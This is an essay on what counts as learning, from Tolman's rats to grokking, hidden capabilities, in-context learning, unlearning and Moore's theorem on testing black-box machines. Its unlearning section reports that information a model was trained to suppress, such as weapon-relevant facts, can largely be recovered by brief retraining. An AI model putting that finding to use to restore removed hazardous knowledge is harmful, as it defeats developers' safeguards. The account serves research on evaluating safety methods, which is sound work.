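A behaviourist who defines learning as a disposition to behave must restrict the conditions under which the behaviour would appear. Most people would speak Finnish after enough years in Finland, but that does not mean they have already learned it. A new condition has to reveal the disposition without producing it. Food at the end of a maze can reveal what a rat has learned, since it gives the rat no information about the turns.

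With that restriction, the behaviourist and the cognitive psychologist can agree about what the rats could do and when they became able to do it, but still disagree about whether to look for something in the rat that explains the disposition. A rat that has memorised a series of left and right turns might run the maze as well as a rat that has stored the layout, but the two should behave differently if the experimenter opens a short cut. The behaviourist can run that test and record the result as one more disposition. After enough such tests, the list of dispositions becomes long, and "the rat knows the layout" is a much shorter way to predict them all.

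Tolman may not have intended to break with behaviourism, although textbooks usually present his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" as doing so. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the maps were metaphors and that Tolman was joining a dispute among behaviourists about how far psychology should depend on physiology. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the last twelve years of his career, and he described his theoretical concepts as "merely an aid to thinking". *Ambivalent Tolman* also calls it anachronistic to read his early work as cognitive psychology, but points out that he invited that reading by writing about animals that "represent" the results of their actions.

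### How psychologists define learning

De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors (2013), in *What is learning?*, define learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. They count anything more than one stimulus at one moment as a regularity. For example, a person who jumps at a click because a bang has always followed it has learned, while a person who simply jumps at a loud bang has changed their behaviour without learning anything.

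The words "result from" make every claim about learning a claim about causes. For example, newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and this reflex later disappears. The change counts as learning if it happens because people have touched the palm so often, but not if the brain would have matured in the same way without the touching. Experimenters could in principle find out by varying how often a baby's palm is touched, without needing to know what had changed inside the baby.

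De Houwer and colleagues say that their definition covers latent learning, because a cause need not come immediately before its effect. The ten unrewarded runs can be a cause of the low error count on day 12, even though the effect appears only once there is food. But they accept that an observer can say learning has taken place only after behaviour has changed at least once. An observer could not yet say on day 10 that the late-rewarded rats had learned the route, but could say so from day 12 and attribute the change to the earlier runs.

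This is reasonable for the late-rewarded rats but awkward for the never-rewarded ones, which had the same ten days of experience but may never count as having learned. Appealing to dispositions works better here, because the late-rewarded rats' success is evidence of what the never-rewarded rats would have done if rewarded.

S. J. Lachman argued in 1997 that the usual textbook definition confuses learning with its product. He defined learning as the process by which an animal's sensory interaction with its environment produces a relatively stable change in how it responds to stimuli. Michael Domjan's textbook similarly defines learning as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour. Under such definitions, a rat can have learned the route even if it has no reason to follow it. They also exclude some changes that a simple behavioural definition would count as learning. For example, someone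 who sprains an ankle walks more slowly as a result of experience, but the ankle is not one of the mechanisms that support learning.

De Houwer and colleagues argue that these definitions are hard to apply. Psychologists mostly do not know what changes inside an animal when it learns, so they infer the change from its behaviour. That inference can be badly wrong if they have guessed the mechanism incorrectly.

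In the 1960s many researchers took classical conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov studied in dogs, to be the unconscious formation of links between stimuli and responses. Experiments then found very little conditioning in people who were unaware of how the stimuli were related. In 1974 William Brewer concluded that there was no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans, and many psychologists lost interest in the subject. But as De Houwer and colleagues point out, people's responses had changed when experimenters paired the stimuli, so the evidence counted only against one explanation of the change.

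The difficulty is different for neural networks. Comparing a network's weights before and after training shows exactly what changed, but training on random data changes the weights too. Someone who defines learning by its mechanism can therefore easily find a change without knowing whether the network has learned anything in particular.

De Houwer and colleagues also count every observable response as behaviour, even electrical activity in the brain, but not the organism's physical make-up. De Houwer and Sean Hughes have since extended the definition of learning beyond living organisms, as the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* reports. By analogy, a neural network's activations seem to count as behaviour and its weights do not. Someone using this definition could then say that a network had learned because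 its activations had changed, even if its answers had not. Forming a hidden association would still not count as learning, only as a possible explanation of it.

Barron, Hebets and colleagues (2015), in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning*, think that no single definition can serve every purpose. They quote more than forty definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning. Someone who models the evolution of birdsong may need to know only how a bird's song changes when it hears others, whereas someone who studies the bird's brain needs a definition that refers to the brain. Barron and colleagues ask researchers to state which definition they are using. They also offer a general idea that most of the definitions can share, of learning as a structured updating of a system's properties based on the processing of new information.

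The advice is sensible, but the general idea is not entirely neutral. Barron and colleagues say that a change in behaviour is one way to find out whether learning has occurred, but is not itself learning. Lachman would agree, but De Houwer would not.

Their collection also includes the ecologists Papaj and Prokopy, who defined learning in 1986 as a reversible change in behaviour with experience. Three years later they declined to define it and listed criteria instead. One criterion is that behaviour changes gradually with continued experience. The late-rewarded rats' sudden improvement on day 12 would not meet it.

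### Performance and knowledge in machine learning

In 1959 the computer scientist Arthur Samuel described his work as programming a computer to behave in a way that people would call learning if they saw it in a human or an animal. His checkers program had learned to play a better game than he did. Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, contrasts this with a view common among philosophers of education, who think of human learning as the acquisition of knowledge. In its strictest form, their view requires a true belief that the learner can justify. Samuel's program met his standard but would have trouble meeting the philosophers', as would a person whose behaviour had changed only through conditioning. Kodelja concludes that whether machines really learn depends on how learning is defined.

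Herbert Simon (1983) defined learning as adaptive changes in a system that enable it to do the same task, or tasks of the same kind, more efficiently and more effectively the next time. This defines learning by improved performance, but the word "enable" leaves some room for latent learning, since a change can enable a rat to do better before it has a reason to.

In 1997 Tom Mitchell published the definition of learning that textbooks now repeat most often. Under this definition, a program learns from experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with more of that experience.

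Suppose an engineer trains a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 possible ordered pairs. The task T is adding a pair, the experience E is a set of 5,000 worked sums, and the performance measure P is the share of the other 5,000 sums that the network gets right. Before training, the network gives one of the 199 possible answers more or less at random, so it is right about 0.5% of the time. After training, it gets every sum right except those that carry out of both columns, such as 58 + 67.

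About a quarter of the sums carry out of both columns. Of the 100 pairs of final digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and so carry. With that carry coming in, the tens digits need to add up to only 9 to carry again, and 55 of the 100 pairs do. That makes 45 × 55 = 2,475 of the 10,000 sums. The network's score has therefore risen from about 0.5% to about 75%, and by Mitchell's definition it has learned. If the engineer instead defines P as the share of double-carry sums that the network gets right, its score after training is zero, so by the same definition it has learned nothing.

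Under Mitchell's definition, when latent learning occurred depends on the performance measure, P. If P counts errors on the rats' ordinary daily run, the late-rewarded rats had learned little by day 11. If P counts errors on the first run after a meal in the maze, they had already learned a great deal during the unrewarded runs. The definition usefully requires the examiner to state the measure, but it provides no basis for choosing one.

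Ryszard Michalski (1986) objected to making improvement part of the definition and instead defined learning as constructing or modifying representations of what one experiences. A visitor who wanders round a town may remember where the station is without getting better at any task they have set themselves. By Michalski's definition they have learned something, as the rats had on their unrewarded runs. People can also learn things that make them worse at a task, such as a false rule about carrying in arithmetic. De Houwer's definition would also count this as learning, since it requires behaviour to change but not to improve.

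Michalski's definition requires an examiner to establish that a representation exists, which is hard in a rat and still difficult in a large network. Barron and colleagues quote a compromise from Neri and Saitta (1997), that a system learns if it acquires declarative knowledge from data "and/or" improves with practice. The "and/or" allows both camps to use the word "learning", but it does not help an examiner when tests of knowledge and performance give opposite results. Such conflicts arise with networks that generalise long after memorising their examples, models that pick up a task from the prompt, and attempts to make models unlearn something.

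### Knowing more and answering faster

A learner can score higher without acquiring new knowledge. Thomas Dietterich (1986) distinguished knowledge-level learning, in which a system gains knowledge that did not follow from what it already knew, from symbol-level learning, in which it only makes better use of the knowledge it has.

Suppose a child adds by counting on her fingers and takes six seconds over each sum. After a month of practice, she remembers the answers and takes two seconds. Her score on a one-minute test rises from 10 to 30, but she could have worked out all 30 answers before the practice if she had had more time. By Mitchell's definition, she has learned if the performance measure P is the number of correct answers in a minute, but not if P is the proportion of correct answers with no time limit.

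Samuel's checkers program did both kinds of learning. It stored the scores it had calculated for positions in earlier games so that it could look them up instead of recalculating them. This was symbol-level learning, because the scores followed from the rules of checkers and the program's own scoring formula. The program also adjusted the formula from experience. This seems to be knowledge-level learning, because the rules don't specify how much a given advantage is worth to a program that can look only a few moves ahead.

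Dietterich took the idea of a knowledge level from Allen Newell, who used it to describe a system by what it knows and wants, without describing how it stores or processes information. An observer attributes knowledge to the system based on what it does, as Dennett's chess player does with an opponent, and so can talk about what a learner knows without looking inside it.

The distinction assumes, however, that a learner knows everything that follows from what it knows. If so, anyone who has read the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win, because the answer follows from the rules. But no person or machine has enough time to work it out, and for real learners, an answer they could reach only after a billion years is much the same as one they do not have.

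### Learning without settling on one program

Mathematicians have made a related distinction precise in a field called inductive inference. Suppose that some computer program computes a function f, which turns each whole number 0, 1, 2 and so on into another whole number. A learner, which is itself a program, sees f(0), then f(1), then f(2), and so on for ever. After each value it puts forward a program as its guess at f. There are two ways to say that it succeeds:

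- **Explanatory learning:** from some point on, the learner never changes its guess, and the program it has settled on computes f correctly.
- **Behaviourally correct learning:** from some point on, every guess computes f correctly, but the learner may keep changing the program.

A learner learns a class of functions if it succeeds on every function in the class. Explanatory learning is always behaviourally correct too, because a learner that has settled on a correct program makes only correct guesses from then on. But Jānis Bārzdiņš showed in 1974 that some classes can be learned only in the behaviourally correct sense. John Case and Carl Smith compared these two criteria and many others in 1983.

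We can describe such a class by first numbering all possible programs. The class contains every function whose first value, f(0), is the number of a program that computes the function correctly except perhaps at finitely many inputs. At those inputs the program may give a wrong answer or run forever.

Suppose the values begin 17, 4, 4, 9, 4, 4, and every later value is 4. Program 17 returns 17 for the input 0 and 4 for every other input except 3, where it runs forever. After each new value, a simple learner can guess a program that looks up the inputs seen so far in a list and runs program 17 on any other input. Once f(3) = 9 is on the list, every guess is correct, but no two guesses are the same program because the list grows with each value. The method works for the whole class because there are only finitely many faults in each case, and the list eventually covers them all.

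A learner that has to settle on one program would ideally list only the faults and then stop. This is difficult because a program that has not answered yet may still answer later, and Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for determining whether it will.

A short argument shows that no cleverer learner can get round this. Suppose that somebody has a learner, L, that succeeds on the whole class in the explanatory sense. We can use L to write a program p on which L must fail. A theorem by Stephen Kleene allows p to make use of its own number, so p returns that number for the input 0. Then p proceeds as follows:

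1. It leaves the next input, x, without an answer for the time being, and sets its answers for the inputs after x to 0, one after another.
2. Meanwhile it runs L on two lists of values. Both begin with the answers fixed so far. One then has 0 at x and the other has 1, and more and more zeros follow.
3. If L changes its guess on either list, p adopts that list's value at x, keeps the zeros that follow it, and goes back to step 1 with the next input.

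If p returns to step 1 forever, it gives an output for every input, and the function it computes belongs to the class. But L changes its guess infinitely many times on that function, so it never settles on one program. If p instead gets stuck at some x, it gives an output for every input except x. Setting the missing output to 0 or to 1 gives two functions, and both belong to the class because p fails to compute each of them only at x. L keeps the same guess for both, and one program cannot compute two different functions. L therefore fails on at least one function in the class.

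The behaviourally correct criterion is less strict than the explanatory one, so more can be learned under it. Explanatory learning does not require understanding, despite its name, because a learner can meet the criterion with any correct program, however long or obscure. An examiner cannot tell whether a learner has met either criterion by watching for a limited time, because the next value might always force a new guess.

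A network that is still being trained can be in a similar position, because its weights may keep shifting slightly while its answers stay right. If we treat each set of weights as a program, the network meets the behaviourally correct criterion as long as its answers stay right, but it meets the explanatory criterion only if the weights eventually stop changing. Some of those shifts may make no difference to how the network works, as when its units are merely reordered, but the explanatory criterion counts any change in the program as a new guess.

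## Networks that have learned by one definition and not by the other

A network can have learned under one definition and not under another. A network may build a procedure for adding long before it gets new sums right. A language model may pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt and retain nothing afterwards. A model that no longer answers certain questions may still contain the answers.

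### Networks that generalise late

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. One table was for division, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 49 comes after 48. The researchers trained the network on half the table and tested it on the other half.

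The network got the training half of the table almost entirely right within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half before 100,000 steps, so stopping at 50,000 would have left a network that had memorised the training half. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all of the other half right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

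The wait for generalisation grows quickly when there is less to train on. When networks trained on about 25% to 30% of a table of permutations, each one-percentage-point cut in that share lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the wait by between five and eight. With the formula x³ + xy² + y, networks did not generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on as much as 95% of the table.

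Researchers cannot tell from test accuracy alone whether anything useful is happening inside a network before that accuracy rises. To find out, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the internal workings of a small network that adds numbers which wrap around at 113, so that 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. There are 12,769 possible pairs. The network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and the researchers tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training sums and then rose to nearly 100%.

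The finished network used a version of the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. On a plain dial with 113 numbers, adding 1 turns the hand by 1/113 of a full turn. This network used five dials, on which adding 1 turns the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum over the five dials of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

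where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Each cosine is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller when it isn't. If the five dials count equally, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 5, while its neighbour, 14, scores about −2. With only the plain dial, 13 would score 1 and 14 would score 0.998, so a little noise could lead to the wrong answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the scores. Removing any one dial's contribution made the network much worse, and removing everything except the five dials made it slightly better. They then measured the loss in copies of the network saved during training. The loss is a measure of error that is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. They measured it once with only the five dials contributing to the scores, and once, on the training sums, with everything except the five dials contributing.

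| Passes through the training sums | Loss on new sums | Loss with only the five dials | Loss on training sums without the dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, the network's answers hardly change. It still gets the training sums right and new ones wrong. But it increasingly depends on the dials for the training sums, and removing them causes more and more errors. The sudden improvement on new sums comes later, when the network loses what it had memorised.

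Nanda and colleagues attribute that loss to weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero at each step. Memorising thousands of sums takes larger weights than using the dials, so once the dials work, weight decay favours them. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues trained their division network without it.

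After 5,000 training passes, an examiner with a held-out test would say that the network has not learned modular addition, and would be right about its answers. An examiner who defines learning as a change in mechanism would say that it is partway there, but that verdict relies on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues identified the network's five key frequencies by studying it after training, and an inspector at 5,000 passes would have had 56 possible frequencies to choose from. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when test performance would jump.

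Later work treats grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one. According to Barez and colleagues, Vikrant Varma and others used this account in 2023 to predict two further effects, which they then observed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised returns to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", a network generalises late and only partly. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks, so it is not an inevitable stage in learning arithmetic.

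*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the addition network as going from "rote memorization to principled understanding". The recovered algorithm is some evidence for this description, but the late jump is very little, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same kind of jump in linear regression, which few people would say understands anything.

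### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

The addition network's general procedure developed gradually, but Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, report an ability that seems to have developed quite suddenly and that ordinary prompts revealed late or not at all. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures. The prompts gave the size and colour as numbers, and the researchers used a separate classifier to judge the results.

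With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. Park and colleagues then took copies saved earlier in training and either exaggerated the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than usual, or altered the activations by adding the component that represents blue. Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 steps.

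Something in the network had evidently changed by the time these methods began to work, because the same push towards blue had failed earlier in training and the two methods started to work at about the same time. The methods may still supply some of the ability instead of only revealing it, since a push towards blue gives the network part of the answer, while food at the end of a maze gives a rat no information about the turns.

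The gap can be much longer than 2,000 steps. Park and colleagues trained a generator on photographs of celebrities but left out women wearing hats. Ordinary prompts failed to produce that combination during two million training steps, but altering the generator's activations produced it after about half a million.

Park and colleagues describe the network at 6,000 steps as competent but not yet performing. An examiner who counts only its responses to ordinary prompts would say that it hasn't learned to combine size and colour. Park and colleagues hypothesise that generative models in general may have such hidden abilities, though most of their evidence comes from simple shapes.

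### Facts that a network can recite but not use

Tolman's rats used what they had picked up on unrewarded runs as soon as they had a reason to. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks often cannot do this. Suppose that a language model's training text includes "Plato taught Aristotle", but never puts the fact the other way round. Lampinen and colleagues expect the following results:

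| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The model can recall the fact, and it can reverse a fact that it has in front of it, but it generally fails when it has to do both. (A real model has read about Plato in many forms, so it would probably pass.)

To control the training data, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks from scratch on invented codes. Each codebook paired 40 input symbols with outputs drawn from a set of 128. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in training only in the codebook's definition, never in an encoded message. The network could reproduce the definition, and it could encode messages using those pairs if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition, its accuracy on such messages was close to zero. Accuracy was also close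 to zero on 200 reversed facts that the researchers had kept out of a training set with 19,800 other reversals.

The researchers also built a computer version of the maze. The network learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze, and passed the other five many times on the way. When they later sent it to one of those five, it did much worse than on the objects it had practised finding. Its score was some way above zero, but it could find some objects just by wandering.

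Whether the network has learned the unused part of a codebook depends on what counts as learning. Michalski's definition requires only a representation of what the learner has experienced, so the network meets it by reciting the matches in that part. Someone who tests whether the network can encode a message with them will conclude that it has not learned them. Appealing to competence does not settle the question, because the network is competent to recite the matches but apparently not to use them unprompted.

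The networks did far better on codes and reversed facts when the researchers put the relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. This helped only if training had included documents in which one part was useful for completing another. Without such training, accuracy was only about 12% on the reversed facts and 6% on the codes. The researchers chose the relevant document themselves, so the experiment shows what a network could do with a perfect search of its training documents, not that it could do the search.

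The networks don't always fail. A network can infer that eagles have wings if nearly everything in the training text that resembles an eagle has them, and the networks handled even reversals fairly well when they could use associations like this. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge earlier studies in which language models combined facts from separate documents, though usually at a low rate.

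### Learning from examples in the prompt

Someone who types "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" into a language model will probably get "late". The examples change how the model responds to "early" without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. The effect disappears if the user starts again without the examples.

This seems to be learning by De Houwer's definition, since a regularity in the input has changed the response. It is not learning for Lachman or Domjan, who require a stable or enduring change. They would presumably also not count it as learning when a person follows an instruction and forgets it a minute later.

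De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tests in-context learning against a mathematical definition of learning called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). Roughly, a learner has learned a task if it is very likely to keep its error rate below a chosen limit. The definition does not restrict how the learner does this, so a model can count as learning even if its weights stay fixed. The usual version, which goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984, tests the learner on cases from the same source as its examples. De Wynter's version is stricter because the learner must still succeed when the source changes.

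He gave four language models up to 100 examples of each of nine tasks and collected 1.89 million answers from each model. One task was to decide whether a string such as 10010 has an even number of zeros (it has three, so the answer is no). Another was to check a route through a maze. He used artificial symbols so that the models would have to rely on the examples rather than recall something similar. In some prompts he replaced the instructions with random words.

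The models improved steadily with more examples, and average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100. With that many examples, prompts with nonsense instructions did about as well as the others, and the order of the examples made little difference. But accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%. On half of the tasks, older methods such as decision trees beat the models' average.

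De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. The usual version of PAC measures only accuracy on familiar cases, so the models' drop on unfamiliar ones would not count against them. His figures may not hold for current models, because the four he tested, among them GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, are now old, and he left out models that always reason at length before answering.

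Another view is that the model already knows how to do the task and uses the examples to work out which task the user wants. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved results for training text that mixes many tasks, and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Suppose a model is choosing between giving opposites and giving synonyms, and each example is four times as probable if the task is opposites. Five examples then favour opposites by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. Even if the instruction favoured synonyms by 100 to 1, opposites would still be about ten times as probable. This may be why De Wynter's nonsense instructions mattered so little once the prompt had many examples.

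The examples may also help a model recall its training data. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that adding examples usually brought out more memorised text. Where the examples improved performance, the improvement correlated strongly with the amount of memorised text, though this does not prove that one caused the other. Recall can hardly explain success with De Wynter's artificial symbols. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, likewise conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

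An unfamiliar task is the best test of whether a model can do more than identify a task it already knows. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* describes experiments in which a GPT-2 model had to work out kinds of mathematical function that were not in its training. It did poorly, and its answers resembled those of a learner that picks the best fit from the functions it already has. A pupil who knew only straight lines might similarly fit points on a curve by drawing the line that passes closest to them.

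The examples change the network's activations. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as an implicit change in the weights. Suppose a connection has a weight of 2 and receives an activation of 3 when the network is given a question on its own, so it passes on 6. With examples before the question, the activation becomes 4.5 and the connection passes on 9. A weight of 3 would have given 9 for the question alone, so here the examples have the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 3.

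This makes in-context learning look more like ordinary training, but it still doesn't count as learning under a definition that requires a lasting change, because the equivalent weight generally differs from one question to the next and the real weight stays at 2.

### Stopping the answers and removing the information

Developers sometimes try to remove something a model has learned, such as private details or information that could help someone build a weapon. This is called unlearning. If the model then fails questions on the subject, unlearning has succeeded by a behavioural definition, but the information may still be in the weights. De Houwer would presumably count the change as more learning, since experience has altered the model's responses again.

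Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has lost this fact completely, then someone who studied its weights could do no better than guess whether its training text had given 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer in the training text, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another.

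Nobody can calculate how much information about a fact remains in a real model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by testing. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and applied an unlearning method to them all. They then briefly trained the model again on four-fifths of the facts, 628 questions, and tested it on the other 157. The extra training could not have taught the model those 157 answers, so if it now got them right, they must still have been in the weights.

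The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on this test divided by the original model's accuracy after the same extra training. When unlearning left the model's other abilities largely intact, the rate for facts from its main training was at least 88% with all three methods tested, so most of the information was still in the model.

The recovery rate slightly overstates what remains, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model gets 80% of four-choice questions right and the unlearned one gets 70.4%, a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing alone would get 25%, so the original is 55 points above guessing and the unlearned model is 45.4 points above it. About 83% of the original's advantage has therefore come back, which would still be a failure for the unlearning method.

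The results were different for the birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model in a short round of training before applying the unlearning methods. The recovery rate was high for one method but below 35% for the other two. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same extra training, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, a rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts make only a shallow, easily undone change to a model. They warn that tests on such facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

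They also checked that their test could detect hidden information. A model learned 98% of a set of invented birth dates, and they then trained it to stop giving them, using a method designed to leave the information in place. Its accuracy fell to 35%, then recovered to 83% after the extra training. But a low score would not prove that information had been removed. If each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, restoring some might not restore the others. The method also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

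*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, distinguishes methods that alter a model's weights from those that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model answers, for instance by editing its activations. Methods that leave the weights unchanged preserve the model's general abilities but may only suppress its answers. Such methods remove nothing by Deeb and Roger's definition. According to *K-Bench*, methods that alter the weights rest on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are enough to reveal what knowledge is left. Deeb and Roger's results are good evidence against that assumption.

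One alternative is to keep the unwanted text out of the training data. Deeb and Roger called this impractical because it means filtering an enormous amount of text and training the model again. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, argues for filtering because it gives models with public weights safeguards that are hard to tamper with. If the filter catches every mention of a fact and nothing else in the text implies it, the weights cannot depend on that fact, and the model hasn't learned it by either definition. The model could still use the fact if a user put it in the prompt.

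### What further behavioural tests could settle

Lampinen and colleagues found out what their networks could and could not do with a codebook entirely by asking for different responses. Park and colleagues altered activations, but their exaggerated prompts revealed the ability to draw small blue circles at about the same stage of training as the alterations did. In both cases a behaviourist with a wide enough range of tests would have found the gap. Knowing which tests to try is hard, though. An examiner who used only ordinary prompts on the celebrity photographs could have waited two million steps and concluded that the ability was missing.

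Further tests can also settle most of the factual questions about in-context learning. Removing the examples shows whether the effect lasts, and testing the model on unfamiliar tasks shows whether it can do more than recognise tasks it already knows. People could agree on these results and still disagree about whether a temporary change is learning. Measuring the activations would not settle that disagreement, because nobody disputes that the activations change and the weights do not.

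Nanda and colleagues calculated both of their main progress measures for grokking from the scores that the network gives to the 113 possible answers, without using its weights or the activations of its hidden units. A behaviourist who counts those scores as responses could do the same calculation, although grokking looks like the clearest case for internal inspection. She could also find the five dials, which appear as regular waves in the finished network's scores. She would need the scores for all 12,769 pairs and some reason to look for waves. The answers the network chooses would not be enough, since they barely change between 1,400 and 9,400 passes.

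Deeb and Roger's test changes a network's weights without requiring anyone to read them. Psychologists have used something similar since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much of a list he had retained by how much faster he could relearn it. He measured only his performance, so a behaviourist can reasonably claim the method. Reading the network's activations can be less informative than this test. Deeb and Roger point out that probes had missed information that users could still get out of some unlearned models by other means. However, the test requires permission to train the model, so a customer who can only send it prompts cannot run it.

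## Whether test responses predict behaviour elsewhere

A customer who can only send prompts to a model has to decide whether to trust its answers to prompts she has not tried. No number of tests can make her certain of those answers unless she already knows something about the model. The mathematician Edward Moore proved this in 1956 for a very simple kind of machine.

### What a finite experiment leaves open

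Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input makes the machine produce an output and either change state or stay in the same one. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes Moore's result that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a further experiment could tell apart from the first. These other machines respond differently to some inputs that the experimenter hasn't tried yet.

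*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example of such a machine. It starts locked, and a coin unlocks it. Pushing the bar does nothing when the turnstile is locked and lets a person through when it is unlocked. Suppose it then locks again. An inspector restarts the turnstile before each test and tries every sequence of two actions: coin then coin, coin then push, push then coin, and push then push. The turnstile responds correctly every time.

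A faulty turnstile that opens on the third push in a row, without a coin, would have passed the same four tests. It has four states instead of two:

| State | After a coin | After a push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Unlocked | Stays shut, moves to "one push" |
| One push | Unlocked | Stays shut, moves to "two pushes" |
| Two pushes | Unlocked | Opens, then locks |
| Unlocked | Stays unlocked | Opens, then locks |

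Three pushes in a row would expose the fault. But an inspector who adds that test still cannot rule out a turnstile that opens on the fourth push or a later one. Vaandrager and Melse explain that if the longest test has N inputs, a machine could behave correctly for N inputs and differently after that.

Tests can set a minimum on the number of states a machine has. A turnstile that sometimes stays shut and sometimes opens when pushed must have at least two. But Fields notes that no finite set of observations can set a maximum. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) concludes that the very next output of a black box can be a complete surprise, and compares any account of the box to a scientific hypothesis, which observations may refute but never prove. We still rely on scientific hypotheses all the time. Fields also stresses that the theorem only rules out proving that a model of a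 machine is complete, and that people can still build a model and use it to design the next experiment.

Moore assumed that the experimenter has neither a list of the machine's states nor the rules for moving between them. An engineer who has a network's weights knows the rules, so the theorem does not apply to her. She can calculate the response to any input, but she has no quick way to check every input.

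### How a limit on size helps

If the manufacturer guarantees that the turnstile has no more than four states, the inspector can be certain whether it works after a finite number of tests. The correct turnstile has two states and the one under test has at most four, which makes at most six in total. We can sort these states into groups whose members no sequence of j inputs can tell apart. When j is 0, there is one group. Each time j increases by one, either some group splits or no group will ever split again. Six states can form at most six groups, so no group can split after j reaches five. There are 2⁵ = 32 sequences of five inputs, and a turnstile that passes all 32 will always respond correctly.

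The same argument works for larger machines. If the design has n states, the machine under test has at most m, and there are d possible inputs, it is enough to try all d^(n+m−1) sequences of n + m − 1 inputs. Engineers have found much more efficient methods, but *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that the number of tests they need still grows exponentially with m − n, the number of extra states. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes this growth as unavoidable and the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box.

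A combination lock shows why the growth is unavoidable. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* describes a machine that advances one state for each correct input in a secret sequence and shows no sign of progress until the sequence is complete. With d inputs and n states, there are d^(n−1) possible combinations, and a tester may have to try them all. If a turnstile opened for free after one particular sequence of twenty coins and pushes, the inspector might need 2²⁰ tests, or just over a million, to find it.

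Real machines can easily have more than twenty extra states. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes-or-no fact a program stores may double its number of states. A turnstile that stored five such facts could have 2 × 2⁵ = 64 states, 62 more than the design. Those extra states could multiply the number of tests by 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Running that many tests at a million a second would take about 146,000 years.

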